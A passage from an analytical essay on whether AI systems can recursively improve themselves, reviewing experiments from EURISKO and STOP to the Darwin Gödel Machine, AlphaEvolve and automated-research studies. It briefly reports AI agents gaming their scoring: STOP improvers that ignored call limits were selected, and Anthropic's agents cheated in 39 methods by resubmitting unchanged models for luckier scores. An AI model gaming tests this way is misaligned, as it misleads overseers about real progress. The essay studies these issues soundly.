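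Researchers can sometimes deal with this by testing an idea at several small sizes and extrapolating. If tests at a thousandth of full size were reliable, a company could run a thousand times as many. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. Those conditions would change only if AI kept getting better at extrapolating from small tests.

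AI could also reduce the number of wasted experiments. In the earlier example with a hit rate of one in fifty, the company needs about 500 tests to find ten successes. If a better model could recognise four-fifths of the failures before testing, without rejecting any good ideas, the company would need only 108 tests, which would take just over one month instead of five. Forethought adds that AI could design more informative experiments and stop unpromising ones early. It cites a survey in which eight AI researchers gave a median guess that a company would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one. The guess is about human researchers, but it suggests that researcher quality matters a lot even when compute is scarce. Whitfill and Wu treat all researchers as alike, so their estimates can't show this effect.

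Considering all this in 2025, Forethought put the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute limits at 10–40%. It defined one as a rise of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute (compute multiplied by software efficiency) in under a year without more hardware. Such a wide range is reasonable given how little anyone has measured.

### Data and feedback from the physical world

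AI can produce some of its own training data. In mathematics, for example, it can write many problems, check its solutions and keep the correct ones. Data on how experts do their jobs is harder to get. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports a disagreement about how long the difficulty of getting such data would hold AI back. Tom Davidson of Forethought expects AI to find much more efficient ways of learning. His reason is that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, with a tiny fraction of the data self-driving cars have needed.

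Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance organisation GovAI, replies that much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Nobody has written down everything people know about running an enormous computing cluster or making advanced chips. Reed suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, it would take months to gather enough data to begin, and the first attempt to use it would fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice tasks for training AI models, says the number of suitable experts to hire is limited. He warns that trying to go too fast will "just produce slop".

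Davidson's example shows that learning from little data is possible, but not that AI researchers, human or artificial, will soon discover how to do it. Reed's argument applies even to a perfect learner, which couldn't learn from records that nobody had made. It could collect its own evidence by trying things out, but would then have to wait for the results.

That wait can be long in the physical world. Ord notes that designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, compared with months for a better training process. A loop confined to software avoids the slowest of these steps but has to use existing chips. Physical steps would again limit its speed if further progress needed better hardware, or skills that an AI could learn only by acting outside a computer.

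## Experiments with programs that improve themselves

A loop confined to software can complete a round in minutes or days, so researchers have built and run small ones. The first attempts date from around 1980. Each experiment lets a program change part of itself while its designers hold the rest fixed, and the fixed part often limits progress.

### AM and EURISKO

In the 1970s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that looked for interesting mathematical concepts. It started with simple ideas about sets, each defined by a short Lisp program. It altered those definitions and evaluated the results using a few hundred hand-written heuristics, or rules of thumb. AM rediscovered concepts such as prime numbers, but after a while almost everything it produced was worthless.

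Lenat later attributed both AM's success and its failure to Lisp. Lisp is close enough to mathematics that a small change to a short Lisp definition often gives another meaningful concept. As AM's concepts became more advanced, their definitions grew longer, and the same kind of change mostly gave nonsense. AM had no way to find heuristics better suited to the new concepts.

Lenat designed EURISKO to fix this by letting heuristics work on other heuristics. The program stored each one as a set of small labelled parts, such as the conditions for using it and the action to take, so that one heuristic could alter part of another. For example, if a heuristic occasionally helped but usually wasted time, a second heuristic could make a narrower version of it.

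EURISKO reportedly became champion at a wargame and designed good integrated circuits, according to *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a LessWrong post. In the wargame, simulated battles provided a check by showing which fleet won. But Lenat also regularly went through the results and removed heuristics he thought were bad, and he credited himself with about 60% of the victory.

This makes EURISKO weak evidence about self-improvement. Lenat never released the code, and in 2009 the LessWrong writer knew of nobody who had reproduced his results. One reader spent half an hour with Lenat's more detailed papers and could not work out what the program's main loop did. Nobody can now say how much of its success came from heuristics the program had improved and how much from Lenat's weeding.

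### Perry's program and Finney's ratio

Mike Perry tried a simpler design in his 1984 doctoral research. Hal Finney described it on the Extropians mailing list in 1999, calling two copies of the same program the "doctor" and the "patient". The doctor altered the patient's heuristics and then tested the patient on a task such as finding a short route through many cities in a fixed time. The score guided the doctor's next alteration. Once the patient had improved, a copy of it replaced the doctor, and the process repeated.

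Perry hoped that each doctor would be better than the last at improving patients, and that the program's ability would grow exponentially. Instead, it improved for two or three rounds and then stopped, because the new doctor could find nothing more to change.

Yudkowsky replied to Finney with the same explanation he would have given for EURISKO. The program's limited set of heuristics applied to a limited set of problems and could achieve only a limited set of improvements. After making them, the program might work faster, but it couldn't improve in any new way. He contrasted it with the chess computer Deep Blue, which played in a qualitatively different way on faster hardware. More speed would only have given Perry's program the same results sooner, as with the compiler that optimises itself. Perry hoped to resume his work on the much more powerful computers of 1999, but if Yudkowsky's explanation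 was right, they would not have helped.

Finney's own explanation was that a program can become harder to improve as it becomes smarter. Each change that made Perry's program better also made it more complicated, so the next doctor had a harder program to understand. He proposed a ratio, the "intelligence gain", which is how much smarter the program becomes divided by how much more complicated it becomes. He thought explosive growth needed a ratio above 1.

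Suppose each round makes a program 10% smarter but 20% more complicated, a ratio of 0.5. After ten rounds, its intelligence relative to its complexity has fallen to 42% of the starting level. If each round instead makes it 50% smarter and 25% more complicated, the ratio is 2, and after ten rounds its intelligence relative to its complexity is about six times the starting level. Finney saw no reason to expect the ratio to stay the same. A program might improve itself easily for a while and then reach a stretch where each gain in intelligence added too much complexity.

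His ratio is useful for thinking about idea difficulty because it attributes the difficulty partly to the program itself, not only to a shortage of easy ideas. However, a ratio below 1 explains a slowdown better than a stop. Perry's program stopped after two or three rounds, which fits Yudkowsky's explanation better. Finney also suggested that the program had reached a local optimum, a design that no small change would improve, although a very different design would be better. He warned against concluding from one deliberately simple program that self-improvement cannot work.

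### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Perry's program could make only the kinds of changes he had provided for, whereas a language model can write new code of almost any kind. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, used a language model to build a much more flexible self-improvement loop. They started with a short program called an improver. Given another program and a way to score it, the improver prompts a language model for better versions and returns the one with the highest score. They then ran the improver on its own code. This changed only the code that called the language model, while the model itself stayed the same.

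An improver's score was how well the program it produced did on a practice task. The main task uses strings of ten bits. A hidden rule labels each string according to whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. The program gets examples, some with wrong labels, and has to predict the labels of new strings. Random guessing gets half of them right.

With GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, average accuracy on fresh examples across five runs started at about 61% and rose over the first one to three rounds, though progress within a run was not always steady. Zelikman and colleagues then tested one of the better improvers, which had been through four rounds, on five tasks not used in those rounds. The table shows the scores of the programs it produced.

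| Task | Starting improver | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A string-editing puzzle | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying many logical conditions at once | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Dividing a network into two parts | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| The original task without wrong labels | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The improver had therefore become better at improving programs in general, at least on small, automatically scored puzzles. GPT-4 had generated search methods such as keeping several promising versions at once and exploring less as the budget ran out.

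Zelikman and colleagues repeated the experiment with two weaker models. GPT-3.5 started slightly ahead of GPT-4, at 65%, but its average score fell as the rounds went on. Only 3 of its 25 runs gained 3% or more. Scores also fell with Mixtral, an openly available model, though more gradually because most of its changes were small and harmless.

This is the most direct test of whether repetition can make up for a poor proposer, and repetition made the results worse. Each improver selects its own successor, so a damaged improver may select an even worse one. When most proposals did harm, an improver that accidentally returned its input unchanged could outperform the others, and improvement then stopped.

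Zelikman and colleagues found most of GPT-3.5's proposals reasonable and creative. The main problem was its code, which was often too simple or wrong. A low success rate can therefore come from poor execution, which better coding ability could fix without any improvement in research taste. The loop also kept only one improver at a time. An outside check that rejected any improver worse than its predecessor might have prevented much of the damage, although it would not have enabled GPT-3.5 to write better improvers.

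Even with GPT-4, a higher score did not guarantee a better self-improver, because skill at the practice task is not the same as skill at rewriting an improver. Scores could also be wrong. One early version of the scoring code reported an accuracy of over 1000% because a program returned its answers in an unexpected format. When the researchers did not strictly enforce limits on the number of calls to the model, improvers that ignored the limits scored higher, and the loop selected them. The loop was also expensive to run, because scoring a single improver means running it on the practice tasks, which takes many more calls to the model.

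### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a theoretical program, the Gödel machine, that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. In practice, such proofs are almost always impossible to obtain. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system changes an agent's code, measures the new agent on a benchmark, and archives it if it can still edit code.

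The agents work on programming tasks using a fixed language model, and improve themselves by changing the rest of the agent, such as its tools and instructions. In each round, a separate model reads records of the agent's failed tasks and suggests a general improvement, which the agent then writes into its own code. Zhang and colleagues argue that because this is itself a programming task, an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at modifying itself.

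The archive prevents one bad change from ruining the whole run. The system is more likely to modify agents that have high scores and few working children. Under its formula, an agent that solves half the tasks and has nine working children gets about the same weight as one that solves a fifth and has none. Every agent that hasn't reached a perfect score keeps some chance, so the system can return to a version that looked unpromising. Twice in the line leading to the best agent, in rounds 4 and 56, the new agent scored lower than its parent but later had descendants that beat every earlier agent on that line.

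Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems in existing Python software, and Polyglot of exercises in several programming languages. They also ran versions of the system with parts removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system after 80 rounds | 50% | 38% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
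| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest agent | 23% | 14% |

The third row is the most useful for judging recursion. In that version, the agents being modified could improve, but the agent modifying them could not. It still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench, though its gains tapered off quickly. Nearly two-thirds of the improvement therefore did not need a self-improving modifier, and up to 11 points may be due to having one.

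The system did much worse without its archive than without self-modification. This is consistent with the earlier result with GPT-3.5, because a loop that always builds on its latest version cannot return to an earlier one after a mistake. About 41 of the 80 agents that the full system generated could still edit code, so nearly half were broken. When Zhang and colleagues removed either the archive or the self-modification, 26 of 80 could still edit code.

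The size of these differences is uncertain. The full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, or $275 for each new agent, while each of the two main comparison runs cost about $10,000, so some of the full system's advantage may have come from the extra spending. A score based on 200 tasks can also easily be off by three or four points by chance. The best agent scored 38% on 50 Polyglot tasks but 30.7% on the complete benchmark, probably in part because choosing the best of many agents on so few tasks rewards luck.

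Some discovered improvements made the agent more precise, such as a tool for replacing specific text instead of rewriting a whole file. Others made it do more work, such as attempting a task several times and using a model to select the best attempt. Better agents generally cost more to run, so part of the gain comes from using more compute.

The gains sometimes carried over to other models. When Zhang and colleagues gave the best SWE-bench agent a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5%, compared with 19% for the starting agent with the same model. But the best Polyglot agent, developed with OpenAI's o3-mini, scored only 1.2 or 1.3 points higher than the starting agent when both used one of two Claude models. Zhang and colleagues cite both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the second suggests that some of them mainly fixed problems specific to o3-mini.

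The run ended after 80 rounds, as planned, and nobody knows what another 80 would have added. Zhang and colleagues expect the fixed language model to eventually limit improvement. Their approach could in principle let an agent rewrite the code that trains its model, but they left that for later work because of the expense.

Later systems change other parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine held fixed. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, because an agent that programs well does not necessarily produce good descendants. Hyperagents, a 2026 system, can also edit the procedure they use to make modifications. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) credits this approach with gains in several domains.

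Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) report in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that the Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluators change along with the agents. It makes these changes within limited periods to keep the signal stable. A changing evaluator can keep a task from becoming too easy, but it also makes progress harder to measure, because a higher score might only mean that the test got easier.

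### AlphaEvolve

Unlike these research prototypes, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has improved the training of the models it uses. It keeps a collection of programs, each a possible solution to a problem. Language models modify some of the better programs, an evaluator scores the results, and the scores influence which programs the models receive next. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a faster model, Gemini Flash, explores many ideas, while a stronger one, Gemini Pro, contributes fewer but better suggestions.

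Google used AlphaEvolve to find a better way to split up large matrix multiplications, which are central to training its Gemini models. The new method made one important kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources.

These savings are worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but the feedback is weak. If a 23% faster kernel cuts total training time by 1%, the kernel took up only about 5% of that time, so even eliminating it entirely would save only about 5%. Google would need 69 savings of 1% each to halve the training time, and each would have to come from somewhere that still had room for improvement.

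The effect on generation time may matter more. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve cut kernel optimisation from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. That could let researchers complete more rounds in a year if kernel optimisation was holding them up.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve depends on an automatic evaluator, which the user normally supplies. An evaluator can be easy to write. Google DeepMind applied the system to more than 50 open mathematical problems and set up most of these experiments within hours. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. These rates are per problem, and the share of individual proposals that worked is certainly much lower.

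Setting up the search can also take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied how experts used AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery. The experts spent many months discovering unstated constraints and adjusting the scoring so that the system moved towards valid solutions. Although the search itself was automatic, people still had to decide exactly what to ask for.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a follow-up a year after the first announcement, reports that algorithms optimised by the system now run across critical parts of Google's infrastructure. This wider use shows that the gains hold outside a benchmark, but not that a version of AlphaEvolve running on a better Gemini finds larger gains than the previous version, which acceleration would require.

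### Karpathy's automated experiments

In early 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set up a simpler loop that he called "autoresearch". He asked an AI coding agent to improve the program that trains a small language model. The agent changed the program, trained a model for no more than five minutes, and checked its score. If the score improved, the agent kept the change and built on it. Otherwise, it discarded the change.

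Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments over two days and found 20 improvements, a hit rate of about 3%. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which cut the time needed to train it to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. On average, each improvement cut training time by about 0.6%.

Karpathy had already tuned this program carefully by hand, but the agent found problems he had missed, such as the lack of a multiplier in one part of the network. He also made sure the agent couldn't change the test to improve its score. *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* reports that the agent could edit the training program but not the data preparation or the evaluation.

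The result is good evidence that a system with mostly bad ideas can make progress. About 97% of the agent's experiments failed to produce an improvement, but it could tolerate the failures because the tests were quick and needed no human judgement. At five minutes each, 700 tests take about 58 hours. If every test had needed a week on a large cluster, the same success rate would have been close to useless.

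This result is much weaker evidence that such a loop could sustain itself. The agent improved the training of a different, much smaller model, so none of the gains made the agent better at research. Even if every improvement had made later experiments correspondingly faster, progress would have slowed if the hit rate had fallen from 3% to below 2.7% over the twenty successes.

Nobody ran a controlled comparison with, for example, random changes or a human researcher given the same number of tests. A second two-day run on the improved program would show how quickly the hit rate falls.

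### Models that train on their own output

A loop can also change the language model itself by training it on text that it or an earlier model wrote. The main worry is "model collapse", in which each generation learns from the output of the one before and the models gradually lose variety. Jiang Zhang and colleagues cite work on model collapse as evidence that even a system with perfect knowledge of itself would face a barrier to self-improvement.

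A simple case shows why collapse can happen without any mistakes in the learning. Suppose a model writes 1,000 phrases, and the next model learns to produce each phrase exactly as often as it appeared in that sample. A phrase that the first model uses once in every thousand has a 37% chance of not appearing at all. If it doesn't appear, the next model never learns it, and neither does any later model. Let *V* be the chance that two phrases picked at random from a model's output are different. With *n* phrases in each sample, the expected value after *t* generations is:

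V(t) = V(0) × (1 − 1/n)^t

With 1,000 phrases per generation, variety halves after about 693 generations, and with 100 phrases it halves after about 69. If the process continues long enough, only one phrase remains. Real language models also make mistakes in learning, which can speed up the decline.

In this example, no new data enters after the first generation. If 10% of every sample came from the original source, a lost phrase that makes up one in a thousand phrases in that source would reappear about once every ten generations. Fresh data can therefore stop the steady loss of variety.

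Fresh data does not remove every problem. Jiang Zhang and colleagues cite a theoretical result that even a tiny share of machine-written data can stop a larger training set from improving the model. If that share stays fixed, the amount of distorted data grows with the training set, so its effect never averages out. This kind of "collapse" limits how good the model can get, rather than making it worse with every generation.

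These results apply when models train on machine-written text without any check on its quality. A reliable checker adds information that the model did not have. Suppose a model answers 100 mathematics problems and gets 30 right. If it trains on all its answers, 70% of its new data is wrong. If a proof checker rejects every wrong answer, the model trains only on the 30 correct solutions and can get better at similar problems.

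Chess and Go provide the strongest evidence that programs can improve themselves. Programs reached superhuman strength by training on games they played against themselves. The strongest versions had no new human games to learn from, but the rules always determined who had won. The programs improved far beyond their starting level, although only at games where results can be checked perfectly and with almost no computation.

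Chen and colleagues surveyed research showing that language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that revision can make their answers worse. In a study of literary translation that covered nine models and seven language pairs, revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. It improved accuracy of meaning much less, and it shifted the text towards the revising model's own habits. Developers have responded by connecting their revision loops to outside signals, such as the results of running code.

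Jiang Zhang and colleagues suggest that loops stop improving because current models cannot form and use an adequate description of their own workings. They compare this to the mathematician John von Neumann's idea that machines below some level of complexity could build only machines simpler than themselves. The hypothesis is hard to test, and the experimental results have more ordinary explanations. Perry's program ran out of changes to make, GPT-3.5 wrote faulty code, and the Darwin Gödel Machine reached the end of its planned run. The programs that mastered Go also improved without detailed knowledge of their own workings, though they were improving their play and not their method of learning.

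A checker still cannot supply ideas that the model never has. If a model solves a type of problem in 1% of attempts, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one correct solution. Training on such solutions can make the model more likely to succeed again. In this case, a faster or cheaper model helps to create a more capable one, because developers can run enough attempts to collect rare successes. If the model's chance of success is zero, more attempts will not produce any correct solutions to train on.

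## Experiments on the quality of AI research ideas

The objection assumes that an AI system left to improve itself will mostly produce bad ideas. Since 2024, researchers have tested this by asking experts to rate ideas from language models, carrying out the ideas, and giving AI agents whole research projects. The results depend heavily on who or what judges the ideas.

### Ideas judged on paper and in practice

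Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, compared human and AI research ideas about prompting, which means getting better results from a language model by changing its instructions instead of retraining it. Forty-nine researchers each wrote one idea on one of seven topics, such as reducing bias or factual errors. A program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, followed the same instructions on the same topics. It read related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest. Another model rewrote every proposal in a uniform style, and 79 experts scored them without knowing whether a person or the AI had written each one.

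The experts rated the model's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty on average, and the human ideas 4.84. They rated the model's ideas slightly less feasible, but that difference could easily be chance. The human writers were probably not at their best, since they spent about five and a half hours each and on average placed their idea at around the top 43% of their own past ideas. The experts also barely agreed with one another. When Si and colleagues split them into two groups, the groups' rankings matched 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

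A year later, in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the model's ideas and 19 of the human ideas from that comparison. Each researcher got a random idea within a preferred topic, could not change its central method, and spent about 100 hours on it. New reviewers then scored the resulting papers blind.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
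|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. They ended up lower than the human scores, but with only 43 projects, this difference could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that experts overrate a model's ideas on paper than that those ideas are worse than human ones. Scores given before the work began predicted later scores poorly, and the model's ideas that had most excited reviewers tended to do worse.

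### Newer models

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested six models newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave the models the research literature up to the end of 2025 and compared the models' proposals with papers that people published in 2026. Eleven reviewers scored 96 proposals and 96 papers without being told which were which. On a 100-point scale, the proposals averaged 39 overall and the papers 49. The gap was 4 points for presentation and 20 for expected success.

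Published papers set a hard standard because researchers have usually dropped the ideas that failed, while nobody had tested the models' proposals. The review was also only partly blind in practice, since reviewers attributed 86% of the proposals to AI, compared with 39% of the papers. The six models did not include the strongest available in 2026. The best in this review, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, beat the human papers on soundness and contribution but trailed them by 9 points on expected success.

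Zhong and colleagues also measured how often the models arrived at the same ideas as people. On average, the models matched human papers 18% as often as human papers matched one another. This rate is a poor guide to quality, because the model that matched people most often, Llama 4 Scout, received the lowest ratings from reviewers. The models often chose the same problems as people but rarely came up with the same solutions. For example, one human paper dealt with a language model that wasted time loading parts of itself into memory, and the researchers retrained the model to reuse the parts already there. One AI proposal left the model unchanged and tried to predict which parts it would need next, though a second proposal from the same AI matched the human approach.

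Reviewers expected proposals with no human counterpart to be the least likely to succeed. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these were weaker ideas rather than opportunities people had missed. That may be right, but reviewers may also distrust unfamiliar ideas, and expert expectations proved unreliable in the 2025 experiment.

### Repetition

Generating more ideas helps only if they differ from one another. In 2024, the program generated 4,000 ideas per topic, but only about 200 were distinct, even though it was given the titles of earlier ideas and told not to repeat them. New ideas became rarer as the program went on, so running it faster would have added few new ones.

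AI models repeat ideas partly because of how people use them. IdeaTaste scores the variety of a set of ideas from 0 to 100, and human papers on machine learning systems score 85. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 17 when it was given only the field, and 53 when each agent had an assigned topic and could see earlier proposals. The same change raised the score of K2 Horizon, a larger model, from 49 to 85. For consumer products, *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that combining models from several companies, or varying the prompts, brings variety almost to the human level. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a different combination of prompts produces more variety than people achieve.

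Greater variety does not guarantee better ideas, however. When Zhong and colleagues made some of their sets of proposals up to 17 times larger, the proposals covered only slightly more of the ideas in human papers. In *rTaste* (2026), models read a new paper and proposed inexpensive follow-up experiments. On average, a team of agents did not propose measurably better experiments than a single agent using the same model.

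### Two unpublished papers

A researcher also has to decide which ideas to test, how to test them and when to give up. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined these decisions by giving agents the central questions of two papers. The original authors had submitted the papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet published them, so the agents could not look up the answers. One paper was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data.

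Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 of credit for running the model, separate credit for experiments, web access, and six days, including a one-day extension. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission. They rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

The researchers found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, so these were not the main problem. The agents could also do the engineering. They repaired faulty rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and the researchers had to fix only one software bug for them.

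The agents failed mainly in how they tested ideas and responded to the results. They began with their most ambitious hypotheses, tried them on small artificial or hand-picked datasets, and dropped them when the results disappointed. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after 5. The other agent gave up on six approaches within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. An AI reviewer rejected every draft, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

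A system can get poor results even from good ideas, because weak tests lead it to reject some of them. Suppose an agent has three good ideas, and a small experiment detects a real benefit only 30% of the time. If the agent tests each idea once, it has a 34% chance of rejecting all three.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. This agent used a real dataset and spent all its credit in just over two days, so not every agent leaves its budget unspent. But the agent spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, began larger tests too late, and again made no new contribution.

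Two rejections are very little evidence about how often agents fail. An agent that could write an acceptable paper half the time would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. Before the experiment, the median estimate among twelve of the collaborators was a 30% chance of a "weak accept" or better, and at that rate two rejections would happen about half the time. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to submit a paper even if they found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research.

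The detailed logs are more informative than the verdicts because they record the same mistakes across different questions and models. But they come from only a few runs, and the collaborators disagree about whether the underlying weakness was creativity, judgement or something else.

### Automated researchers with a score to improve

Claude Opus 4.8 did much better when it could measure its own progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used it to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. It could see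 what the other agents had tried, but it could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved the small model's results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen, Wen and Kirchner selected for further testing also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the original size. In simulated conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour, these methods helped in almost every case.

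For comparison, 28 AI safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The researchers submitted about four ideas per problem, whereas the agents' score is the best of roughly 150. The experiment shows that many attempts with feedback can beat a few careful attempts without it. That is an advantage for the agents in practice, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and the researchers earned $150.

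As with the Darwin Gödel Machine, choosing the best of many scores also rewards luck. If 150 methods are equally good and their scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner will appear about 8 points better than it is. Testing on an unseen benchmark largely removes this problem, provided nobody uses that benchmark to choose the winner. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used their unseen benchmark to choose the methods for the simulated conversations, so those conversations provided a further independent test.

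The agents' ideas were very similar. For flattery, 98% of their methods trained the small model on its own non-flattering answers. Agents that explored more widely did not score higher, and starting from a human idea did not help either. In two further runs, the agents had to propose more novel methods. In the simulated conversations, the resulting method worked much better for one problem and worse for the other. Lack of variety therefore did little harm on these tasks, though it might matter more once the agents had exhausted the standard methods.

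In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways to improve the behaviour of a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it raised the stronger model's score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But this made the stronger model better behaved rather than better at research, so it did not complete a self-improvement loop. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect slower progress on bad behaviour that appears only in tasks that take days, because each test would take much longer.

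### Why the checker matters

The two studies used the same model on very different tasks, so they are not a controlled comparison. The most obvious difference is that the Anthropic agents had a quick and fairly reliable checker. An invented example shows why a checker matters so much when good ideas are rare.

Suppose a system generates 10,000 ideas, of which 1% are good. A checker accepts 90% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones, so it accepts 90 good ideas and 495 bad ones. Only about 15% of the accepted ideas are good, even though the checker judges about 95% of all the ideas correctly. If only 0.1% of the ideas are good, the checker accepts 9 good ones and about 500 bad ones, and the share of accepted ideas that are good falls below 2%.

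| Share of bad ideas accepted | Good share of accepted ideas, if 1% of proposals are good | Good share of accepted ideas, if 0.1% of proposals are good |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 1.8% |
| 0.5% | 65% | 15% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

Generating ideas ten times as fast leaves all these percentages unchanged. The system accepts ten times as many ideas a day, both good and bad. Whether that helps depends on how much damage the bad ones do. Suppose each good idea adds 1% to a system's performance and each bad one takes away 0.1%. Ignoring compounding, the 585 accepted ideas in the first case add about 40%. In the second case, the accepted ideas do more harm than good, so generating ideas faster makes performance fall faster.

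A falling hit rate therefore makes the results less trustworthy, as well as slowing research as described in the 1998 argument. In this example, if good ideas become ten times rarer, the checker has to accept about a tenth as many bad ones to keep the quality of accepted ideas the same. False successes could easily have outnumbered real ones in Karpathy's automated experiments, so he had good reason to check the agent's 20 improvements on a larger model. A test that accepted 5% of bad ideas would have passed about 35 of his 700 experiments by mistake.

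Mathematics is at the other extreme because it has a check that most AI research lacks. Programs called proof assistants can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so an invalid proof almost never passes. Even if only one attempt in a million succeeds, nearly every accepted proof is correct, so generating attempts faster is simply an advantage. This may help explain AI's rapid progress in mathematics. However, a proof assistant cannot determine whether a theorem is worth proving, or whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

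Language models can judge ideas cheaply, but in 2024 the best AI judge that Si and colleagues tested separated highly rated ideas from poorly rated ones with only 53% accuracy. A checker that accepted 53% of good ideas and 47% of bad ones would raise the share of good ideas from 1% to just 1.1%. *Ideation Arena* (2026) collected over 6,000 blind comparisons by experts and tested 14 newer models as judges. The models still disagreed with the experts, especially about which ideas were feasible.

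Repeated attempts can also exploit a checker's mistakes. If a worthless method has a 5% chance of passing a noisy test, submitting it 14 times gives it a better than even chance of passing at least once. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those cases an Anthropic agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a luckier score. One of these resubmissions reached the top three for its problem, but none is among the methods that the study reports.

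In the example, adding a second, independent test with the same error rates would raise the share of good ideas among those that pass from 15% to 77% if 1% of proposals are good, and from under 2% to 24% if 0.1% are good. But the two tests must have different sources of error. Running the same flawed benchmark twice reduces random errors but not systematic ones, such as a bias toward methods that work only on small models.

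### Measuring and training research taste

A system can also avoid bad results by proposing fewer bad ideas. In the example, raising the share of good proposals from 0.1% to 1% helps as much as making the checker ten times stricter. Proposing better ideas depends on research taste, which the AI Futures forecasters had to estimate with little direct evidence.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures one part of the quality of AI research ideas, skill at designing experiments and interpreting their results on a given problem. The model under test proposes experiments, and the same second AI writes the code in every run. Each run has 40 hours of computing time on one chip. A model that matches a human expert's 40-hour score in 20 hours has a "compute multiplier" of 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight unpublished AI research tasks and compared each model with the best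 expert on each task.

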